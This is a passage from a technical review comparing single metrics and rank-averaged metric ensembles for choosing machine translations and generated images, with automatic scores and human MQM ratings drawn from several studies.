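| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

On each of the fourteen metrics, the best single-metric result comes from selecting with that same metric. This is true by definition for QE metrics but was not guaranteed for reference-based ones.

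Second place usually goes to a closely related metric, such as MetricX-QE when outputs are scored by MetricX. When they are scored by COMET22, however, chrF comes second, ahead of every neural metric except COMET22 itself. This fits the correlations that Pombal and colleagues report for English–Chinese. Across translations of the same source, COMET22's scores correlate at 0.67 with chrF, 0.62 with XCOMET-XL and 0.56 with CometKiwi22.

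Selecting with MetricX cuts the MetricX penalty by more than half, from 1.58 to 0.656, but chrF for the same translations falls from 57.2 to 50.3. Good paraphrases and fluent translations with invented content both share fewer characters with the reference, so the drop in chrF doesn't show which became more common. Some of the drop may not come from selection, because the baseline is greedy decoding, and unselected samples are probably already further from the reference in wording than greedy output is. The study reports no scores for unselected samples.

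Translations selected with MetricX, MetricX-QE or XCOMET-XXL score below greedy decoding on both COMET22 and BLEURT, which are neural metrics. Kovacs and colleagues say that neural selection loses to greedy decoding on lexical metrics and beats it on other neural metrics, but the second claim is too simple. MetricX selection appears to improve the translations considerably when checked with XCOMET-XXL, but to make them slightly worse when checked with BLEURT.

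### Ensembles on outside metrics

The noNCnoLex ensemble can be tested with five metrics that had no part in the selection, two XCOMET metrics and three CometKiwi metrics. Its main members are MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi. The table compares rankAvg with each of these members used alone. It omits the regional metrics, which were also in the ensemble for eight of the language pairs.

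| Scored with | Greedy | Average of the five members | Best member | rankAvg with noNCnoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.2 | 85.5 (MetricX) | 85.8 |
| XCOMET-XL | 77.8 | 79.0 | 80.0 (COMET22) | 80.8 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.5 | 79.3 (COMET22) | 80.0 |
| CometKiwi23-XL | 68.2 | 69.3 | 70.0 (COMET22) | 70.4 |
| CometKiwi22 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.7 (COMET22) | 78.6 |

On XCOMET-XXL, the ensemble scores 3.5 points above greedy decoding but only 0.3 above selecting with MetricX alone. On the other metrics, its margins over the best member range from −0.1 to 0.8. Kovacs and colleagues write that, when scored by metrics from the two families, this ensemble outperforms any individual metric from outside them. This holds on four of the five metrics, but on CometKiwi22 selecting with COMET22 alone does marginally better. They tested differences from greedy decoding for statistical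 significance, but not differences between ensembles and single metrics, so it is unclear whether a margin of 0.3 is meaningful.

On XCOMET-XXL, the ensemble gains 3.5 points, while its five members gain 1.9 on average. For a developer who doesn't know in advance which metric will work best, comparing the ensemble with its average member is more useful than comparing it with its best. The best member also depends on the metric used for scoring.

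Lexical metrics are a stricter outside test of a neural ensemble because they aren't trained on human ratings, so they can't share errors learned from those ratings. On chrF, rankAvg with noLex, which has no lexical members, scores 55.6. Selecting with COMET22, the ensemble's best neural member by this measure, scores 55.3, and greedy decoding scores 57.2. The order is the same on the other three lexical metrics, where the ensemble beats COMET22 by 0.2 or 0.3. Selecting with the ensemble therefore loses some overlap with the reference compared with greedy decoding, but slightly less than selecting with COMET22 does.

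This comparison leaves out YiSi, which Kovacs and colleagues class as a semantic metric. YiSi is part of the noLex ensemble. Selecting with YiSi alone gives better lexical scores than selecting with the ensemble, 54.5 against 52.3 on chrF++ and 62.6 against 66.7 on TER, where lower is better. YiSi compares texts word by word, much as lexical metrics do, so the ensemble's small lead over COMET22 may come partly from including it.

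The qe group gives better evidence that combining metrics helps. Greedy decoding scores 77.3 on BLEURT. Selecting with any one of the group's four main metrics lowers that to between 75.6 and 76.8, while rankAvg with the whole group raises it to 77.7. The group also scores better than its best member on YiSi and all four lexical metrics, though still worse than greedy decoding on those five. The group contains no version of BLEURT, YiSi or any lexical metric, so similarity between related metrics is a less likely explanation here than with XCOMET-XXL. However, BLEURT was trained on human ratings, as the group's members were.

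Adding a closely related metric helps much less. Combining MetricX with MetricX-QE improves on MetricX alone by at most 0.2 points on eleven of the twelve outside metrics, and by 0.6 on TER. On XCOMET-XL, the pair scores 79.7, compared with 79.6 for MetricX alone. The larger noNCnoLex group, which adds COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi, scores 80.8, though COMET22 belongs to the same family as XCOMET-XL. The correlated-error model predicts this pattern.

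The two-step procedures show what happens when one metric gets more of the decision. In noncQE(N)noncnolexMBR, MetricX-QE does the filtering for most language pairs, and non-lexical reference-based metrics choose among the N candidates that remain:

| Candidates kept | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.668 | 85.9 | 55.9 |
| 32 | 0.596 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| 16 | 0.533 | 86.0 | 54.1 |
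| 4 | 0.450 | 85.4 | 51.5 |

As the filter keeps fewer candidates, the MetricX-QE score continues to improve. XCOMET-XXL stays level down to 16 candidates and then drops, while chrF falls throughout. Filtering to 16 or 32 candidates takes less computation than the single-step ensemble and scores no lower than its 85.8 on XCOMET-XXL. At four candidates, the filter determines most of the final choice, and further gains on its own metric no longer carry over to the others.

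### The four rules compared

Kovacs and colleagues also report scores for every combination of group and rule. These are test scores, although they appear under a development-data heading. The table's caption labels them as test data, and the greedy scores match those in the main test results on all fourteen metrics.

For noNC, the rules compare as follows. XCOMET-XXL is the only one of these four scorers outside the group.

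| Rule | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rankAvg | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 57.4 |
| rankMed | 1.28 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 57.9 |
| rankMax | 1.11 | 85.1 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| rank75q | 1.13 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 57.3 |

rankAvg, rankMax and rank75q score within 0.2 of each other on XCOMET-XXL. Theory predicts differences this small when metrics have correlated errors. rankMed scores worse than the others on the three neural metrics but better on chrF.

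Changing the group has a larger effect than changing the rule. The next table gives the widest gap between rules within any one group and the gap between the best and worst of the nine groups under rankAvg.

| Scored with | Widest gap between rules | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| BLEURT | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| chrF | 1.6 | 7.9 |

A group that contains a metric will tend to score well on it, which explains part of the gap between groups. But the five groups without BLEURT still differ by 2.5 points on BLEURT, while the rules differ by at most 0.5 points within any one of these groups.

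The result for rankMax with topQe looks wrong. It scores 71.2 on CometKiwi23-XL, although that metric is one of the three in topQe. rankAvg with topQe scores 73.3, and selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL alone scores 71.4. The rankMax run may have omitted CometKiwi23-XL by mistake. Excluding this result reduces the widest gap between rules on MetricX from 0.25 to 0.21.

The median in noNC leans towards lexical metrics because the four lexical metrics and YiSi tend to rank candidates alike and make up a large share of the group. If the group has nine metrics, these five are a majority, so a candidate that all five rank in their top ten has a median rank in the top ten, regardless of its MetricX rank. If CometKiwi22 is a tenth member, the five are exactly half and need little support from the rest. Regional metrics reduce this effect for the African and Indian languages, but it still appears in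 the average over all language pairs.

In other groups, the median moves towards the largest set of similar metrics. Six of the ten main metrics in noLex belong to the COMET family. Switching from rankAvg to rankMed in that group raises XCOMET-XXL from 87.3 to 87.6 and lowers chrF from 55.6 to 54.3. In topQe, two CometKiwi metrics outnumber MetricX-QE, and the same switch worsens the MetricX-QE penalty from 0.527 to 0.726. Anyone who uses the median therefore needs to know which metrics in the group tend to agree.

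### The same rule applied to images

Image generation offers a test with different scorers. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so developers can generate many images and keep the one that scores highest.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, selected images with three scorers. The Aesthetic Score Predictor estimates how people would rate an image's visual quality and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human preferences that cover both. Because the three scores are on very different scales, the ensemble averages their ranks with equal weights, which is rankAvg with three metrics.

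The main experiment used the image generator FLUX.1-dev and the 200 prompts in the DrawBench test set. The computing budget allowed about 96 candidates per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that was not used in the selection, graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality. The researchers then averaged the grades.

| Selected with | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
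|---|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| average rank of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score lowers their CLIPScore, and vice versa. The ensemble ranks second on each member metric and first on Gemini's grade, where it gains 3.9 points, compared with 2.8 for ImageReward. This relative advantage is larger than the one the translation ensembles had over their best members on XCOMET-XXL. The ensemble also gets the highest Gemini grade under two other search methods, which refine the noise in small steps instead of drawing new noise. But these results rest on one image for each of 200 prompts, with no margin of error and no human ratings.

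On a second test set, T2I-CompBench, the ensemble came second to ImageReward in all six categories, with between 71% and 85% of ImageReward's gain. This set has 1,800 prompts about colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers of objects and more complex scenes, and it mostly uses separate models to check whether the image is correct. Selecting by aesthetic score alone made five of the six categories worse than no selection, and Ma and colleagues blame that scorer for the ensemble's result. Because a score for beauty is mostly error in a test of correctness, the ensemble failed Yang and colleagues' condition from drug screening, that every scorer perform fairly well.

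Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, took over the same three scorers and the same average-rank rule. Their generator builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, and their search carries forward the partial images whose completed versions do best. With 390 images per prompt, the results on DrawBench were:

| Selected with | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
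|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic score | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| average rank of all three | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

The ensemble again ranks second in every column. All three columns are scores from metrics in the ensemble, so they don't test it on a left-out metric. The ensemble is a compromise that keeps about half of the possible gain in aesthetic score and CLIPScore, and three quarters in ImageReward.

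The single-scorer rows do include scores from metrics not used for selection, and these show the same conflict between how an image looks and how well it matches the prompt. Selecting with ImageReward raised the other two scores slightly. Small differences in these results may be due to chance. When Riise and colleagues used the ensemble for ordinary best-of-N, the ImageReward score was 1.21 with 54 images but 1.16 with 195.

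### Outside metrics with the same errors

The main objection to left-out scoring is that the outside metric may share the selecting metrics' errors. For example, XCOMET-XXL was not in the noNCnoLex ensemble, but like most of the metrics that were, it was trained on human ratings. In the correlated-error model with a correlation of 0.5, about a third of an ensemble's apparent lead over a single metric was false.

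Pombal and colleagues studied how far such errors spread. They drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and ran MBR decoding with four metrics. On English–Chinese, selecting with COMET22 raised the COMET22 score from 87.22 to 88.38. Scores on XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi22 and MetricX also improved, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET is used to select the translations.

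They then looked at individual translations. As a baseline, they replaced the model with a 70-billion-parameter version, so that any improvement came from a better model and not from selection. COMET22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they kept the small model and selected with COMET22, this share fell to about 63%, and most of the other translations scored higher on COMET22 but lower on chrF. Where chrF didn't change, COMET22 rose by almost two points on average.

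Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET22 scores in a similar way, though less. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.75, so COMET22 would be a poor outside check on BLEURT. A comparison with human scores from WMT 2024 showed the same kind of distortion in a system that selected with COMET. Disagreement with chrF alone would have been weaker evidence, because chrF's own errors could have caused it. Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may be biased against translations that neural metrics select, and nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from bias on either side.

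In the same competition, Tower-V2 used COMET for MBR decoding, while the organisers' preliminary ranking averaged MetricX and CometKiwi scores. The ranking therefore scored Tower-V2 with a small ensemble of metrics that it had not used for decoding. Tower-V2 came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but human judges did not rank it first in every pair.

Kovacs and colleagues' results are a similar reason for caution about metric scores. Selecting with rankAvg and noNC scores 85.2 on XCOMET-XXL, below the 85.5 for selecting with MetricX alone, but human annotators later rated the noNC translations best.

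Language models used as judges also have biases. When Pombal and colleagues used one such judge, Prometheus 2, for MBR decoding on Chinese–English translation, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET22 fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Gemini's grades of the images are therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the three scorers.

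Interference is milder when a metric influences the output less directly. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million with a quality estimation (QE) metric. Filtering with CometKiwi22 improved all nine neural and lexical scores over random sampling in every language pair they tested. Metrics still tended to give higher scores to models trained on data selected with the same metric or a related one, so the scores couldn't be used to determine which filter was best.

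### Correcting the compromised metric

MintAdjust, the correction from Pombal and colleagues, predicts a compromised metric's scores from those of other metrics. It uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and replaces the affected system's scores with the result.

The test used Tower-V2's WMT 2024 translations and compared the corrected COMET scores with human rankings. It measured agreement by soft pairwise accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a metric orders pairs of systems as people do and with similar statistical confidence. AutoRank, the competition's ensemble method, rescales each metric's average for every system and then averages across metrics. Pombal and colleagues' variant, AutoRank-Ins, rescales the scores of individual translations. Both ensembles here average CometKiwi, XCOMET, MetricX and chrF.

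| Method | All pairs with Tower-V2 | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank-Ins | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all pairs, the correction improves COMET by 0.0001. Among strong systems it improves COMET by 0.007, which is still small for a test with only one affected system. The outside metrics are no more accurate here than the compromised one, and averaging them doesn't help. AutoRank and XCOMET have identical figures, and AutoRank also scores 0.8199 when built only from QE metrics or only from neural ones. This is probably because all of them placed Tower-V2 in nearly the same position with nearly the same confidence, so averaging them would change little.

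The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction. With only reference-based metrics, both neural and lexical, AutoRank rose to 0.8340, AutoRank-Ins to 0.8457 and MintAdjust to 0.8512. With only lexical metrics, all three fell to about 0.6 or below. Pombal and colleagues found the better set by comparing results on the test data, so its advantage may partly be luck.

These ensembles evaluate finished translations rather than select among them, so they are not evidence for or against the four rank rules, but they are relevant to how the rules can be tested. MintAdjust corrects a metric by using others that interference has distorted less. After selection with noNC, the two XCOMET metrics and the two larger CometKiwis could still be used for this correction, although all four are related to COMET22. After selection with the full set of metrics, the study has no metric left outside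 the ensemble.

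## Human judgements of the selected translations

Metrics left out of the selection may share errors with the metrics that made it, so Kovacs and colleagues also had people mark errors in the chosen translations under MQM. They sampled 400 source segments for each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam. One rater scored all the versions of a given segment, so that a rater's strictness affected every method equally. Raters saw the surrounding document for the German and Chinese pairs, but only the segment itself for the other four.

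For all six language pairs, the raters scored greedy decoding, the human reference translation, selection with MetricX or MetricX-QE alone, and four ensembles. Two ensembles use rankAvg, one with the noNC group of commercially usable metrics and one with noNCnoLex, which leaves out the lexical ones. The other two first keep the 32 candidates that score best on MetricX-QE. The broad version then chooses among these with MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi, while the MetricX-only version uses just MetricX. For the African and Indian languages, all the ensembles except the MetricX-only version also use regional metrics.

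The table gives the average penalty, so lower is better:

| Method | All | German | Chinese | Swahili | Hausa | Hindi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| human reference | 1.80 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| MetricX | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.15 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60 |
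| rankAvg with noNC | 1.27 | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| rankAvg with noNCnoLex | 1.28 | 1.83 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| two-step, MetricX only | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| two-step, broad | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

The gap of 0.25 between greedy decoding and rankAvg with noNC is equivalent to one fewer minor error in every four segments, or one fewer major error in every twenty. The two rankAvg ensembles and the broad two-step ensemble all beat greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001). Selecting with MetricX-QE alone produced significantly worse translations than greedy decoding, and selecting with MetricX alone produced slightly worse ones.

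The averages in the overall column give the German and Chinese pairs only about three quarters of the weight of the others, which suggests that they include fewer than 400 segments for each of those pairs. Weighting all six pairs equally would change the gap only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Raters scored four more methods on the German and Chinese pairs only: selection with COMET22, XCOMET-XXL or CometKiwi23-XXL, and rankAvg with all the metrics. They scored selection with each regional metric on the languages that metric was built for. In total, there were 24 comparisons between a single metric and greedy decoding. The single metric did better in six, though never significantly, and significantly worse in another six. The ensembles that mix metric families did better than greedy decoding in all 20 of their comparisons, though once by only 0.01. These 20 results aren't independent, because the ensembles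 share metrics and were all compared with the same greedy translations.

Kovacs and colleagues tested each method against greedy decoding but did not test the ensembles against single metrics. They nevertheless claim in their introduction that the ensembles have a significant advantage over single metrics. The claim is probably right for MetricX, since the gap (0.32) is wider than the one that was significant against greedy decoding. It is less certain for COMET22, the best single metric on the German and Chinese pairs. COMET22 averages 2.36 on those pairs, compared with 2.39 for greedy decoding and 2.19 for rankAvg with noNC.

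Some of the paper's prose doesn't match its table. According to the text, rankAvg with noNC is the best system on every pair except Hindi, and greedy decoding beats the reference on every pair. In the table, rankAvg with noNC comes first only for Swahili and Hausa, and the reference beats greedy decoding for Chinese.

The broad two-step ensemble matches the best overall score with far less computation. For language pairs without regional metrics, it needs about 4,200 metric calls per source segment if the filter also cuts the pseudo-references to 32, while rankAvg with noNCnoLex needs about 65,700.

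The ratings also help to settle a disagreement among the automatic metrics. Averaged over all 14 language pairs, the translations selected with MetricX and MetricX-QE score well above greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL but below it on BLEURT and COMET22. The human raters agreed with BLEURT and COMET22. An outside metric can therefore give the right answer, but the automatic scores did not show in advance which one to trust.

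### Accuracy, fluency and other errors

Kovacs and colleagues group the MQM penalties into accuracy, fluency and everything else, which covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats:

| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| rankAvg with noNC | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
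| rankAvg with noNCnoLex | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| two-step, MetricX only | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| two-step, broad | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Compared with greedy decoding, rankAvg with noNC removes 0.10 points of accuracy errors and 0.15 of other errors, and leaves fluency almost unchanged. Its advantage over MetricX is 0.32 points, of which 0.28 come from accuracy. Selecting with MetricX alone achieves most of the improvement in style and terminology, but adds accuracy errors that outweigh it. The ensemble keeps the improvement without adding those errors.

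One would expect this if the metrics agree on good style but miss different mistranslations. Kovacs and colleagues similarly suggest that each metric has its own biases towards bad translations, and that combining metrics reduces the effect of any one metric's biases.

More than half of MetricX's overall loss in accuracy comes from Chinese–English, where its accuracy penalty is 2.57, against 1.72 for greedy decoding. No selection method matched greedy decoding on accuracy for this pair, although rankAvg with all the metrics came close at 1.74. In the other five pairs, rankAvg with noNC made fewer accuracy errors than greedy decoding.

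These breakdowns are less certain than the totals. In the paper's table, the rows for each error type have the same significance marks as the totals, and even a fluency difference of 0.01 is marked as significant at p < 0.001. The marks were probably copied, so it is unclear which differences within an error type are significant.

### "Has it shipped?"

The segments that people rated included the online seller's message, where averaging two metrics' ranks lost a real difference in quality. The Chinese answer begins with "not yet", and only the customer's question in the preceding sentence makes clear what hasn't happened.

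Kovacs and colleagues list the translation that each method chose. The table shows how each translation renders "not yet", with the human penalty and four of the metric scores. Lower is better for the penalty and MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

| Chosen by | Rendering of "not yet" | Human penalty | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
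| MetricX; XCOMET-XXL | "don't have it in stock yet" | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-QE | "hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | "was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| COMET22 | "not yet" | 1 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| rankAvg with noNC or all | "not yet" | 2 | 0.608 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| rankAvg with noNCnoLex; two-step, broad | "no" | 2 | 0.552 | 0.998 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
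| two-step, MetricX only | "is not yet ready" | 5 | 0.432 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The false translation reads smoothly and has the best score on both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL. But it scores worst on CometKiwi23-XXL, ties for worst on COMET22, and is second-worst on MetricX-QE. The study worked on single segments, which may help explain the error. Without the customer's question, "not yet" could well mean that the item isn't in stock yet.

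MetricX is in the noNC group, but the translation it ranked highest wasn't selected when the other metrics' ranks counted equally. Combining the metrics prevented a serious error in this case, but the ensembles' choices still weren't the best available. They received 2 penalty points each, while the greedy translation received 1 and the choices of MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL received none. Kovacs and colleagues describe the ensemble's choice as one that all the metrics prefer, but several of the other translations score higher on COMET22 and on MetricX.

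The penalties also show how noisy a single rater can be. "It was not ready yet" received no penalty, while "it is not yet ready" received 5 points for accuracy, although they mean nearly the same thing. The noNC choice differs from the greedy translation only in lacking "and" after a comma, but it received 2 points and the greedy translation received 1. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford several raters per segment, which would have let them check the ratings' consistency. Random inconsistency mostly averages out over hundreds of segments, but a rater's lasting preference for certain wordings would not.

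### Where combining metrics did not help

Combining two metrics from the same family gave almost no benefit, as the correlated-error model predicts. The MetricX-only two-step ensemble scored 1.53, slightly better than MetricX alone and level with greedy decoding. Its accuracy penalty, 0.95, was also close to that of MetricX alone. Raters didn't score the rankAvg ensemble of the same two metrics, but its automatic scores are very similar.

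For English–Hindi, MetricX alone scored 0.70 and rankAvg with noNC scored 0.78. The ensemble's translations had fewer accuracy errors (0.25 against 0.32), but MetricX's had fewer errors of style, terminology and convention (0.14 against 0.26), which gave MetricX the better overall score. The broad two-step ensemble also scored 0.70, and rankAvg with noNCnoLex scored 0.71. A developer who knew beforehand that MetricX suited Hindi would have gained nothing by combining it with other metrics. But that knowledge would have to be specific to the language, because MetricX was significantly worse than greedy decoding for Chinese.

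Using more metrics didn't always help. For English–German, rankAvg with all the metrics scored 2.07, the same as COMET22 alone, while noNC did better at 1.89. The full set adds XCOMET and CometKiwi metrics. Raters scored two of these individually, XCOMET-XXL (2.74) and CometKiwi23-XXL (2.96), and they were the worst selectors for German. Including them may have led the ensemble to choose worse translations. But they were also poor selectors for Chinese, where the full set had the best score of any ensemble, 2.43. These differences between ensembles are too small to support a firm conclusion.

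Including lexical metrics in the ensemble also made little difference. The two rankAvg groups, noNC and noNCnoLex, have almost the same overall penalty, and each is better on three of the six pairs. Even though the four lexical metrics have up to 44% of the votes in noNC, they didn't do the harm that their weak correlation with human scores might suggest. They also didn't clearly help to catch wrong facts.

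Kovacs and colleagues also split the German and Chinese results by text type, because they suspected that metrics would do worse on material unlike their training data, such as speech transcripts and social media posts. They found no clear pattern. XCOMET-XXL did badly on the German speech transcripts, with 5.43 against 3.59 for greedy decoding, but MetricX had its largest loss in German on news. rankAvg with noNC beat greedy decoding in five of the seven text types and lost on news in both language pairs. Few of these differences are significant, because splitting 400 segments by type leaves few in each.

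Raters judged translations from only one of the four rules for reducing ranks to a number, rankAvg. The human evidence therefore supports averaging ranks but provides no direct evidence about rankMed, rankMax or rank75q. Their automatic scores are close to those of rankAvg in most groups, but the same automatic scores were misleading about MetricX. The ratings also cover only one older generator, Gemini 1.0 Pro.

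### How well the metrics agree with the raters

For most metrics, the budget did not cover human ratings of the translations they selected. To estimate how these metrics would have done, Kovacs and colleagues calculated how closely each metric's scores agree with the MQM scores of the translations that people did rate. They report Kendall's tau, which is based on how often a metric puts two translations in the same order as the rater did. It is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance.

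The table shows some of these correlations. The reference-based metrics used the 128 samples as pseudo-references, as they do in selection.

| Metric | Chinese | German | Hausa | Swahili | Hindi | Malayalam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.289 | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.211 | 0.097 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.166 | 0.065 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| average of these two | 0.304 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.203 | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.155 |
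| BLEURT | 0.271 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.187 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.159 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.275 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.336 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.201 | 0.093 | 0.168 | 0.178 |
| COMET22 | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.088 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| average of the last three | 0.348 | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.220 | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.187 |

All the correlations are low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.187 means that the metric orders about 59% of pairs as the rater does. Averaging three COMET metrics beats every individual metric on four of the six language pairs, but its overall lead over XCOMET-XL is only 0.009. Averaging MetricX with MetricX-QE correlates slightly less well than MetricX alone.

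This evidence is weaker than the ratings of actual choices. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that the rated translations are a biased sample of the candidates. The combinations average scores instead of ranks, and none uses the same set of metrics as an ensemble that people judged. The paper also doesn't state whether the correlations compare translations of the same source sentence or of different ones. A metric could correlate well across sentences by detecting which ones are hard to translate, which wouldn't help it choose among candidates for one sentence.

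The correlations suggest that single metrics don't fail for lack of human references. On five of the six language pairs, MetricX and COMET22 each correlate better with the raters' judgements when they use the samples as pseudo-references than when they use the real reference. A human reference gives only one of many good translations, and some references in the study were poor. A large set of samples may better represent the range of acceptable wordings.

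### Earlier studies of single-metric selection

Kovacs and colleagues were surprised that single metrics did so badly, because earlier studies had found that people preferred metric-selected translations to ordinary output. The best documented is *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, by Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021). They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters, ran MBR decoding with several metrics, and had professional translators score the results using MQM.

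For English–German, beam search had an average penalty of 2.03. Selecting with BLEURT reduced it to 1.57 or 1.66, depending on the version of the metric, and both improvements were significant. Selecting with chrF raised it to 2.14, and selecting with YiSi raised it to 2.45. For German–English, BLEURT reduced the penalty from 0.35 to 0.30 or 0.27, but the paper marks neither difference as significant.

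*Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) also includes an MQM evaluation of MBR decoding with pools of 50 candidates. Kovacs and colleagues count it among the studies in which raters preferred selected translations to greedy ones.

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, ran the most useful comparison for judging ensembles, because their raters scored both single metrics and a combination. The combination was their tuned reranker, which added up the scores of four QE metrics and the generator's own log-probability, using weights fitted to maximise COMET on separate data. One group of raters scored translations from 1 to 5 for all four datasets, and experts annotated two of the datasets by a version of MQM. Higher is better in every row:

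| Test | Beam search | COMET-QE alone | MBR with COMET | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| English–German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 3.90 |
| English–French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| English–German, large model, MQM | 95.66 | 93.47 | 94.38 | 96.20 |
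| English–Russian, large model, MQM | 79.78 | 76.25 | 83.65 | 85.97 |

Selecting with one QE metric was worse than beam search in all six tests. MBR decoding with COMET was better than beam search in four, and the combination was better in all six, significantly in three. Counts of individual errors follow the same order for English–German. The experts marked 139 major errors in the beam search translations, 204 after selection with COMET-QE and 109 after selection with the combination.

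These results support combining metrics, and they come from a different research group that used different generators and older metrics. But unlike rankAvg, the combination averages scores with fitted weights and includes the generator's log-probability, which penalizes very unlikely translations. The combination also had a pool of up to 200 candidates, while MBR decoding with COMET had 50. The comparison with COMET-QE alone is fairer, because that metric was one of the four in the combination and had a pool of the same size.

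### Are newer models too fluent to benefit?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that single-metric selection used to work because older systems wrote awkwardly. A metric that favours smooth text would choose a much better-written translation, which would outweigh a few added mistranslations. Gemini already writes fluently, so selection would add mistranslations without improving the writing.

Part of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. Freitag and colleagues list the categories of major error that changed most when BLEURT made the selection:

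| Major errors | English–German, beam search | with BLEURT | German–English, beam search | with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 | 7 | 6 |
| mistranslation | 70 | 58 | 33 | 23 |
| awkward style | 66 | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| omission | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

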